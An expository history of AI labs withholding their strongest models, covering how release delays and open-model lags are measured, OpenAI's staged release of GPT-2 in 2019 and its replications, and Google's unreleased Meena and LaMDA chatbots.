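# When AI labs held back their strongest models: documented cases from GPT-2 to 2026

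## What it means to withhold a model, and how the delay is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce language, software code and much else. The companies that build the strongest ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, normally offer access to them free or for a fee, but not always right away. Some models have stayed inside the developer for months after training ended, others have reached only a few chosen outsiders, and some were never released. Withholding a model means keeping a finished or nearly finished model, or its strongest version, from the general public for any reason. The first well-known case was in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

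Whether such a delay helps the developer, its rivals or the public depends a good deal on how long it lasted, and the measured length depends on which start date is used.

### From training to public use

Developers first pre-train a model on text and other data gathered in bulk, the stage that takes the most computing power. The resulting model can continue a passage of writing but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers and teaching it to refuse some requests.

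Staff can start using a model at almost any point after pre-training. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper adds that staff may work with versions the public never gets, such as "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

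Next, testers from other organisations try to make the model cause harm or break its rules, a practice known as red teaming. The developer may then give selected customers or partners restricted access. General release follows, when any customer can use the model. A last step, which many developers never take with their best models, is to publish the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

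Real projects don't always follow this order neatly. Testing often overlaps with post-training, and some developers publish weights on the day of release. "Finished" can therefore mean several different dates. If a model completed pre-training in January and post-training in March, its outside testers reported in May, and it went on general release in July, the delay would be six, four or two months, depending on which date counted as the finish. A company that wants to look prompt could truthfully count from May, and a critic could truthfully count from January.

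For real models, the earlier dates are often missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collected developers' public statements, found that they frequently say outsiders tested a model but not for how long. Internal use is documented even less, because customers don't see it and, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, governments and the public generally can't either. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Until developers do so routinely, most completion dates will come from a passing mention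 in a system card (the developer's own report on a model), an interview or a leak.

### Four forms of withholding

Access to a model comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the options in six levels:

- fully closed, where outsiders can use no part of the system;
- staged release, where the developer lets the system out gradually and studies the risks in between;
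- hosted access, where people use the model through a website or app on the developer's servers;
- access through an API, a programming interface that lets customers build the model into their own software;
- downloadable, where users obtain the weights;
- fully open, where the training data and code come too.

At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether to give access to everyone or only to people it approves.

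The gradient describes how much access outsiders have. A history of delays also has to consider what the developer still holds and what it has said publicly. On that basis, the cases fall into four forms, and a single model can move from one to another over time.

A developer can release a weaker version of its model, either a smaller one, as with GPT-2, or the same model with some abilities switched off. Nearly every commercial model has limits of that kind, so the term "withholding" is useful only when the developer has a much stronger version that it could release but chooses not to.

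A developer can limit access to selected users. If the model runs on its own servers, the developer can monitor what those users do and cut them off. Downloads restricted to approved users are much harder to police, because any of those users can pass the files on. In 2022 Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to offer its Stable Diffusion model on hosted servers before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

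A lab can announce a model before releasing it. Epoch AI's table of models therefore gives OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Some announcements come with no release date. Solaiman counts Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed even though both companies had described them publicly, and warns that developers can pick flattering samples for such announcements.

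A lab can also keep a model entirely internal, in the extreme case with most of its own staff unaware that the model exists. Labs may do this for reasons other than danger. Stix and colleagues cite TestGen-LLM, a software development system that Meta used only on its Instagram and Facebook platforms. They also cite Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and they infer that anything it builds before then will probably stay internal.

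*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which means that a component is available, from access, which means that people have the resources and skill to use it. A generally released model can still be too expensive for most people. The dates in the cases that follow are when models became available.

### Why a delay might preserve a lead

The plainest argument is that outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Both companies have a commercial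 interest in making the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the copying helped.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures, observes that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own AI research, which shortens the leader's lead. The post treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but still favors release.

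Rivals also benefit from proof that a result is possible. Research on this scale is expensive, and much of the risk lies in not knowing whether a given approach will work. Once one company has achieved a result, others can invest with more confidence, even if they learn nothing about the method. Announcing a model with its test scores gives rivals this proof but none of the model's outputs. Restricted access provides the proof and lets people chosen by the developer see a few of the outputs. Rivals get neither only if the model stays secret.

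Internal use might even lengthen a lead. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the company with the best model uses it for AI research, gets a better model sooner, and has less and less reason to sell either. This was largely a forecast when they wrote in April 2025. A year later, Charnock and colleagues wrote that developers were increasingly using highly capable models internally to automate AI research. It is hard to judge from outside how much faster this makes the leader.

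### Why it might not

All of this assumes that the model is the main thing a rival lacks, but rivals can also get a company's ideas in other ways. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Bostrom noted that the large companies regularly published their methods, and that staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved. Companies have since become more guarded about publication, but people still change jobs. Bostrom also observed that copying takes time and effort, so an originator stays ahead for a while even when it hides nothing. Some part of any lead would therefore have existed without the delay.

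Rivals may also build an equally strong model independently, particularly if performance depends mainly on something they can buy. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the computing power used to train it, its release period and its developer. At the frontier, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. If that is right, a competitor with as many chips will build a model about as strong as the withheld one, whether or not it ever sees it.

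The same study found that technique counted for much more below the frontier, and some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as small developers did. Secrecy about technique could therefore hold back followers with fewer chips. But techniques that spread through the whole field cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period, so the longer a model is withheld, the less computing power it takes to match. The data are of limited use here because they end in March 2025, rest mainly on one test and include only released models.

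A delay can use up a developer's lead as well as protect it. Bostrom gives the example of a developer that needs six months of safety work after its system is otherwise complete. In a close race, a less careful rival may take the lead during those months. If the developer withholds only the public version and keeps training successors and using them internally, it may not lose any ground to rivals, but the gap between its models and what the public has will grow. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns about this growing gap and recommends delaying release only if development and internal use slow down too.

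### Lag from release and lag from completion

Return to the invented model. Training ends in January, general release comes in July, and in October somebody publishes an open-weight model that performs as well. The lag from release, July to October, is three months. The lag from completion, January to October, is nine. The two figures always differ by the length of the delay:

lag from completion = delay before release + lag from release

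The lag from release measures how long customers depended on closed models for this level of ability. For three months, they had to use the developer's own service, with whatever safeguards it imposed, or another closed model of equal strength. After October they could download an equal model and run it themselves. The lag is easy to calculate because both dates are public, but it leaves out the six months in which the developer had the model and the public did not. It would have been negative if the company had waited until November, because people could have downloaded an equal model a month before they could use the original.

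The lag measured from completion comes closer to the developer's real head start over open-weight models. But it is still unclear when a model counts as "finished", and this measure assumes that the model completed in January is the same as the one released in July. If six months of post-training improved the model a great deal, an open-weight model may have overtaken the January version by August.

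The effect of the delay depends on when the open-weight model would have appeared if the company had released its own model in January, and neither figure shows that. If the open-weight model's makers depended entirely on the closed model's outputs and needed three months to exploit them, they would have matched it in April, so the delay added six months to the company's lead. If they worked from published research and their own chips, they would have finished in October anyway, and the delay added nothing. The observed dates are the same in both cases. In the second case, a January release would have produced a nine-month lag from release, so a three-month lag can result from a long delay as easily as from a fast rival. Distinguishing the two cases requires other evidence, such as signs of distillation, or rivals who reached the same level before they had anything to copy.

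A rival lab may also finish a model months before publishing it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts seven months from the publication of OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 to the production of a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, and 23 months to an equally good open-source model from Meta. But DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so the gap between the publication of GPT-3 and that of Gopher was 19 months.

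The measured delay also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag in early 2026, counted from release, at four months if the open model must only be statistically hard to distinguish from the closed one, and at six months if its estimated score must be higher. Epoch AI cautions that its figure may be too low because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

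Both lags can be calculated only after another model has matched the withheld one. *How far behind are open models?* makes the general point that we can measure how long ago the best open models' current level of performance was first reached, but can only forecast when they will match today's best closed models. A model that is still internal has no lag from release yet, and we know only that its lag from completion is at least the time since training ended, provided that nobody else has secretly matched it.

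## GPT-2: nine months of staged release in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in the same style for a page or more. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, but specialised systems did all three better.

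GPT-2's writing was uneven. OpenAI reported that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable. The model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that staff had chosen the published samples by hand.

### The February decision

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but held back the full model, the training data and the training code. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, recalls in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI knew this was unusual. He described the usual routine for a new model as publishing the paper and releasing the code and the model.

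OpenAI said it withheld the full model because people might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that GPT-2 would make them much cheaper.

OpenAI wrote that some researchers already had the skill to reproduce and publish its results, so it did not think it could keep the capability to itself. It reasoned that holding the model back would at first limit how many organisations could do so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences, though it did not know how much. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, concedes that before the announcement OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly other labs would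 publish similar systems.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long argued over how to publish work that others could misuse, and promised to return to the subject in six months. The February announcement did not promise to release the full model or give a schedule of stages. OpenAI added the plan for a staged release in a May update. The later report says OpenAI chose staging from the start, which makes the experiment look more planned than it was.

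### Four sizes, four dates

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the report, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

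OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and older articles use those figures. The last two dates are when OpenAI published *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* and *GPT-2: 1.5B release*. The final release came a little under nine months after the announcement. OpenAI had finished training before the announcement, so it had the model to itself for somewhat longer.

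In May OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model, partly because it judged that many others could already train one as capable. It also began sharing the two larger models with selected researchers. In August OpenAI said it expected to release the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind.

### Who studied the model, and on what terms

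Four institutions signed up as partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone trained the model further.

The agreement let partners use GPT-2 only for internal research. They had to send OpenAI a report every four weeks and any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

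Terms like these give the developer control over the evaluation of its own model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that auditors in an ordinary staged release might lose their early access if they shared unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access. OpenAI selected its own partners for GPT-2 and, for the Cornell work, also generated the text. Nothing suggests that it suppressed a finding about the model, and it published some unflattering ones.

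### Cornell's credibility scores

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested stories that a person had picked from the model's output, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found such stories credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Solaiman and colleagues report the early results by model size. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 per cent of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for the real articles.

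Kreps and McCain ran a second study, dated October 2019, with no human selection, because somebody flooding the internet with thousands of stories would not have time to pick the good ones. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

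The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 0.65-point difference between the first two was followed by a rise of only 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote in the comments that they thought a machine had written it.

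OpenAI said in November that the small increase in credibility score, from 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model to 6.91 for the full model, made it more inclined to release the full model. Anyone could already download the smaller model and use it to produce fake news, so withholding the full model could prevent only the additional harm from its slightly more credible text.

This is a sensible way to think about the decision, but the data behind it were thin. Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents. The average also doesn't show how good the best stories were, which matters most to anyone who can choose which ones to use. Of the 200 readers, 19 gave the full model's story perfect marks, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. The models wrote every story from the same sentence about a ship. The study did not cover spam, phishing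 or impersonation, which were all on OpenAI's February list.

Staging also made the final step look smaller. The full model scored 0.84 points higher for credibility than the 355-million model, the largest OpenAI had published before August. Most of that increase came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI released about two months before Kreps and McCain reported the size of the increase. When it released that model, OpenAI said the credibility results it had so far made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. A developer that compares each new model only with its last release can justify releasing almost anything if the steps are small enough.

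### Extremist text, detection and signs of misuse

Middlebury's researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on separate small collections of white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing, then compared the vocabulary and topics of the results with the source texts. The adapted models quickly learned each ideology's language, and their output mostly matched its positions, but they made mistakes. The white supremacist version once produced an attack on Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had set out such arguments to rebut them.

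The study showed that the misuse was feasible, but it did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone. It compared adapted models with the original GPT-2, not different sizes of GPT-2, so it gave OpenAI little help in deciding whether the largest model was too risky to publish.

In May OpenAI published a simple program to tell GPT-2's text from human text. It was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model but only 74 per cent for the largest; guessing would be right half the time. By November OpenAI had a better detector, built on another language model, RoBERTa, that recognised the largest model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy.

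OpenAI had said in August, however, that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. If 1 per cent of a million posts are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind, it will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged posts will be human. OpenAI therefore said that platforms should combine the detector with human judgment and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

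Fine-tuning made detection harder still. OpenAI had also tried using GPT-2 itself as a detector, based on the probability the model assigned to each text. This method was correct 83 to 85 per cent of the time on text from the original model, but only 76 per cent after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews. Middlebury tried a detector from GROVER, a system for generating and recognising fake news built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. It missed most of the fine-tuned models' text but rarely flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers concluded that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

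Detection was also an argument for releasing the model. Detectors trained on a large model's output worked well on smaller models' text, but those trained on a small model's output worked much less well on larger models' text, so outsiders needed text from the largest model to build good defences. The GROVER paper similarly argued that publishing large generators helps defenders. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the benefits but replied that release also enables misuse and that the defences are incomplete. OpenAI had already met part of the need for text in May, when it published about 250,000 samples from each model while withholding the largest models.

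OpenAI also watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed spam and phishing, but OpenAI had seen no code or documentation for either. This is reasonable evidence about amateurs but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, very little evidence about skilled criminals or governments, which don't plan on public forums. They add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

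### The replications

While OpenAI and its partners were at work, other people were building their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to announce one. Leahy (2019) published two posts about it on 6 June. In one, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would release a full-size model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

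He had no funding and had never worked with this type of model. Google had given him free computing time through a programme for researchers, and he trained the model for about a week on hardware he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million version, which he described as technically the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

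After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, Leahy announced on 13 June that he would not release the full-size model. The model had also turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. In his *Addendum* he published its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on three standard tests. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2.

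Leahy still thought the faults in his copy were easy to fix and that somebody could save a lot of computing by starting from it. He also felt that releasing it would undermine his message. OpenAI's delay survived this first challenge partly because the copy was poor and partly because Leahy was willing to be persuaded not to release it.

By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. OpenAI offered this as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The number is a minimum. OpenAI found such conversations awkward because they concerned unpublished, proprietary systems, and Solaiman and colleagues write that they were largely unable to learn the status of other replication efforts.

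Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 later in August. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted GROVER's published code and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model's perplexity scores were similar to those of OpenAI's model on most tests.

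They gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that if they could build the model, many others could too, so keeping it secret protected nobody. They also argued that defenders should have a large language model because such models were the best tool for recognising machine-written text. Their release let anyone download a model of about GPT-2's full strength more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

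Better-funded developers were building models larger than GPT-2. By August the chip company Nvidia had trained one of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a completed staged release. By then the delay was useful only as a demonstration, because it no longer kept the capability from anyone.

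Some developers followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's creators held back the model's largest versions at first. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided not to release some of its own. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the GPT-2 version then public.

### Publicity, openness and the argument over norms

The decision was unpopular from the first day. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers saw it as a deliberate attempt to create hype and attract media attention. Many also thought it damaged academic openness, because others could not easily check or repeat the work.

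The accusation of hype became associated with the phrase "too dangerous to release". *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, uses the phrase to describe the tone of the media coverage. OpenAI's announcement is more tentative and does not contain the phrase. But a lab can expect such headlines when it announces that it is withholding a model because criminals might misuse it. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that the February announcement had brought the lab sudden public attention, and that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution while others called it a publicity stunt.

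Critics could also point to OpenAI's commercial interests. VentureBeat, reporting on the August release, noted that OpenAI had changed its non-profit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Both came after the announcement, so they show that OpenAI stood to gain from attention, but not that it withheld the model to get it. OpenAI also admitted its doubts at the outset, paid for months of research into the risks, and then gave the model away, which is some evidence against a pure stunt. None of this settles what its staff had in mind, and they may well have been both sincerely worried and pleased with the coverage.

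The complaint that withholding GPT-2 hurt open science applies whatever OpenAI's motive was. A well-funded lab could train its own GPT-2, while an academic without $50,000 of computing had to wait or become a partner. VentureBeat reported that critics were particularly concerned about scientists without the resources to replicate the model. Solaiman and colleagues accepted the point in principle, writing that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing power. Gokaslan and colleagues also complained that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with questions about the model and its evaluation, without success.

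The essay in The Gradient argued that suppressing access is the right response only to certain dangerous technologies, and that GPT-2 was not one of them. It said withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would slow later research. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, addressed the common comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without ruining society. It responded that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much easier GPT-2 made deception, which nobody had yet measured in February.

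The best defence of OpenAI was that it was practising on a fairly harmless model so that the field would have some habits in place when a harmful one came along. CSET reported that people in AI policy largely welcomed the decision for this reason, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. The day after the announcement, fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which took no final position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. But it agreed that judging such risks needs people from several fields who know the history of related technologies.

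Staged release could be useful practice even if others replicated GPT-2, as long as people learned from it. OpenAI discussed publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit body, in March, and the two began a joint project in June. Salesforce tried out a process based on that work before it published its own language model, CTRL. But CSET observed that the field did not agree on firm norms in 2019. In 2023, Solaiman found that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it had no standard length. She also noted that serious research on social effects can take weeks to years.

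### Clark's second thoughts

In an unusually frank 2024 essay, Clark, who had helped make the decision and had since moved to Anthropic, writes that every misuse on the February list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He considers the most disruptive use of language models so far to be mass-producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

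He thinks OpenAI went wrong by imagining attackers as skilled and well funded as itself. Few such attackers exist, and abuse spread only after companies had built interfaces that anyone could use. He also regrets that OpenAI made claims it had not tested. It could cite a study of fake news articles but had done no experiment on impersonation. If he is right, releasing the full GPT-2 in February 2019 would probably have done little harm, although OpenAI could not have known this then.

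Clark also suspects that the slow release backfired. He thinks people saw OpenAI break with custom and wanted to prove it wrong, so they built and published their own models, including OpenGPT-2, GROVER and CTRL. Some evidence supports this. Gokaslan and colleagues said they set out to copy the model because OpenAI had not released it, and CSET describes Leahy's original plan as deliberate defiance. But the number of copies is a poor measure of harm, because if OpenAI had published the full model in February, nobody would have needed to copy it and everyone would have had it six months sooner. The backlash made matters worse only if it drew people into the field who went on to build stronger models than they otherwise would have, and Clark offers no evidence that it did.

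His last argument is about cost. He takes a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubles it to be cautious. By his rough arithmetic, the same training cost about $250 by 2024, or $500 if also doubled. He concludes that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. This is a strong argument against trying to keep a model of GPT-2's strength out of circulation permanently. It is weaker against a nine-month delay, because the cost of training a copy would have fallen much less in that time, and OpenAI had claimed in February only that holding the model back would give people more time.

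## Meena and LaMDA: Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2023

Less than three months after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, researchers at Google described Meena, a larger language model built for conversation. Google never released it. The same project later produced a much stronger model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which Google demonstrated at a conference in 2021 and also kept from general release. OpenAI reached the public first with a chatbot of this kind when it launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

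Google said much less in public about its decisions on Meena and LaMDA than OpenAI had said while delaying GPT-2, so most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from former employees, accounts of staff meetings and one newspaper investigation.

### Meena's conversation test

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether a single large model, Meena, could hold a conversation on any subject. Older chatbots relied on hand-written rules and stored replies, whereas Meena learned only to predict the next words of a conversation from up to seven earlier turns. It had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Google trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, about eight and a half times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-2.

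To score Meena, the researchers had paid raters chat with it about anything they liked and judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks, so it isn't specific. The researchers used both measures because a bot can score well for making sense by giving vague replies. In a version of the test with fixed prompts, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70 per cent for making sense. The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies and called the result the sensibleness and specificity average.

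People scored 86 per cent on this measure and Meena scored 79. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the four other chatbots, each scored 56. The comparison was a little unfair to some of them. Microsoft's XiaoIce scored 31, but volunteers tested it mostly through one shared account, which its developers said harmed its performance. The test also used Mitsuku's free web version, not the one that had won prizes. But Meena's lead of 23 points is large enough that it was probably the best talker of the five.

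A basic version of Meena began repeating itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations, in one case telling a user over and over that it would love to go to Japan. A simple rule that threw out repeated replies raised the score from 74 to 79.

The test's limited coverage was the more serious problem for the release decision. An extra filter removed potentially offensive replies before the raters saw them, so the score doesn't measure how often the unfiltered model produced them. The fixed prompts also left out the kind of factual questions people ask a search engine.

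In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, a post on Google's research blog on 28 January 2020, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) said that Google was not releasing even a research demonstration of Meena because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that Google might make the trained model available "in the coming months" to help other researchers, but it did not.

### LaMDA's training for safety and accuracy

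Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA on 18 May 2021. The Next Web (2021) described it playing a paper plane and Pluto, and complaining as Pluto that it was an under-appreciated planet. Google's accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, said the most important question about any of the company's technologies was whether it adhered to the company's AI Principles, and that Google was working to bring conversational abilities into more of its products.

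Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues published the full description, *LaMDA*, in January 2022. They reported that the largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and had trained on 1.56 trillion words. Pre-training took nearly 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own chips.

Making LaMDA larger improved its safety only slightly. The researchers wrote a list of things it should not do, such as making harmful suggestions or showing unfair bias, and measured the share of replies that broke none of the rules when people tried to provoke it. After pre-training alone, the version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8 per cent, the one with 8 billion 87.5, and the largest 88. The training text contained plenty of offensive conversation, and larger models learned to imitate all of the text better, including the offensive parts.

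Google's researchers trained LaMDA to score its own replies. Crowd workers held 8,000 conversations with it, some ordinary, some on sensitive subjects and some designed to make it break the safety rules. Other workers rated each reply, and the researchers trained the model to predict the ratings. In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded any whose predicted safety was too low, and sent the one that ranked highest for quality.

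Google trained LaMDA to look things up to make its answers more accurate. LaMDA drafted a reply, sent queries to a search system, a calculator or a translator, and rewrote the draft using the results. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was almost over before her first solo exhibition. The search found no support for this, and the final reply instead said, correctly, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

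The largest model improved on every measure:

| Share of replies, per cent | After pre-training | After all further training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Specific | 49.8 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Supported by a source, among replies with factual claims | 57.9 | 73.2 |

These results are good for a research project, but they would worry anyone planning a product. About one reply in 21 still broke a safety rule, and more than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims had no reliable source behind them. The safety test was deliberately hard, so ordinary users would have seen fewer bad replies, but the researchers warned that their testers mostly found common faults and missed rare ones. Rare faults matter at Google's scale. If 500 million people each received one reply and one in a thousand was unsafe, half a million of them would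 see an unsafe reply.

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA remained below human level in safety and accuracy, and that this was "not the final version" but a recipe for eventually making models fit for products. In *LaMDA*, a blog post published the same month, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) called it very early work with significant limitations. The public had no access to LaMDA, but Cheng and Thoppilan mentioned that researchers across Google were already using the pre-trained model widely, including for work on writing computer programs.

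### What executives turned down

The main source on Google's decisions is a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It centres on Daniel De Freitas, who started the chatbot as a side project while working on YouTube, and Noam Shazeer, who joined later. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. Both men declined to be interviewed, so the account relies on other people.

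| Proposal | What happened | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Meena, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 | Leadership refused, citing the AI principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020 |
| Access for outside researchers | Executives refused | Unnamed people |
| Use in Google Assistant, the company's voice helper, from 2020 | The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives did not offer the chatbot to the public | Unnamed people |
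| Public demonstration | Executives refused | Unnamed people |
| Release of a version of LaMDA at Google's May 2022 conference | Google considered it and decided against it | Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed in 2022 |

Some of these may overlap, since a limited release like GPT-2's would have included access for outside researchers. Google did not dispute the overall account. A spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years". It is still uncertain which reason decided each case.

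Lemoine, who had published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient, says Google dropped the planned release because his conclusions were causing controversy inside the company. Google says his concerns had no merit and that he broke its rules on employment and data security. Lemoine may be right about the timing, but his account needs particular care because he has an obvious interest in appearing to have influenced the decision.

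In August 2022, 15 months after Pichai's presentation, Google eased its restrictions slightly by opening a limited version of LaMDA to some members of the public through an app called AI Test Kitchen. It still did not make the model generally available.

### The reasons, and who gave them

Google's official reason for withholding the chatbots was safety and fairness. Pichai had announced seven AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to identify drone targets. One principle required that AI tools be "built and tested for safety". Nemade says leadership cited the principles when it rejected Meena. The published research makes that believable, because the researchers had not measured Meena's safety, and LaMDA still fell short on safety two years later.

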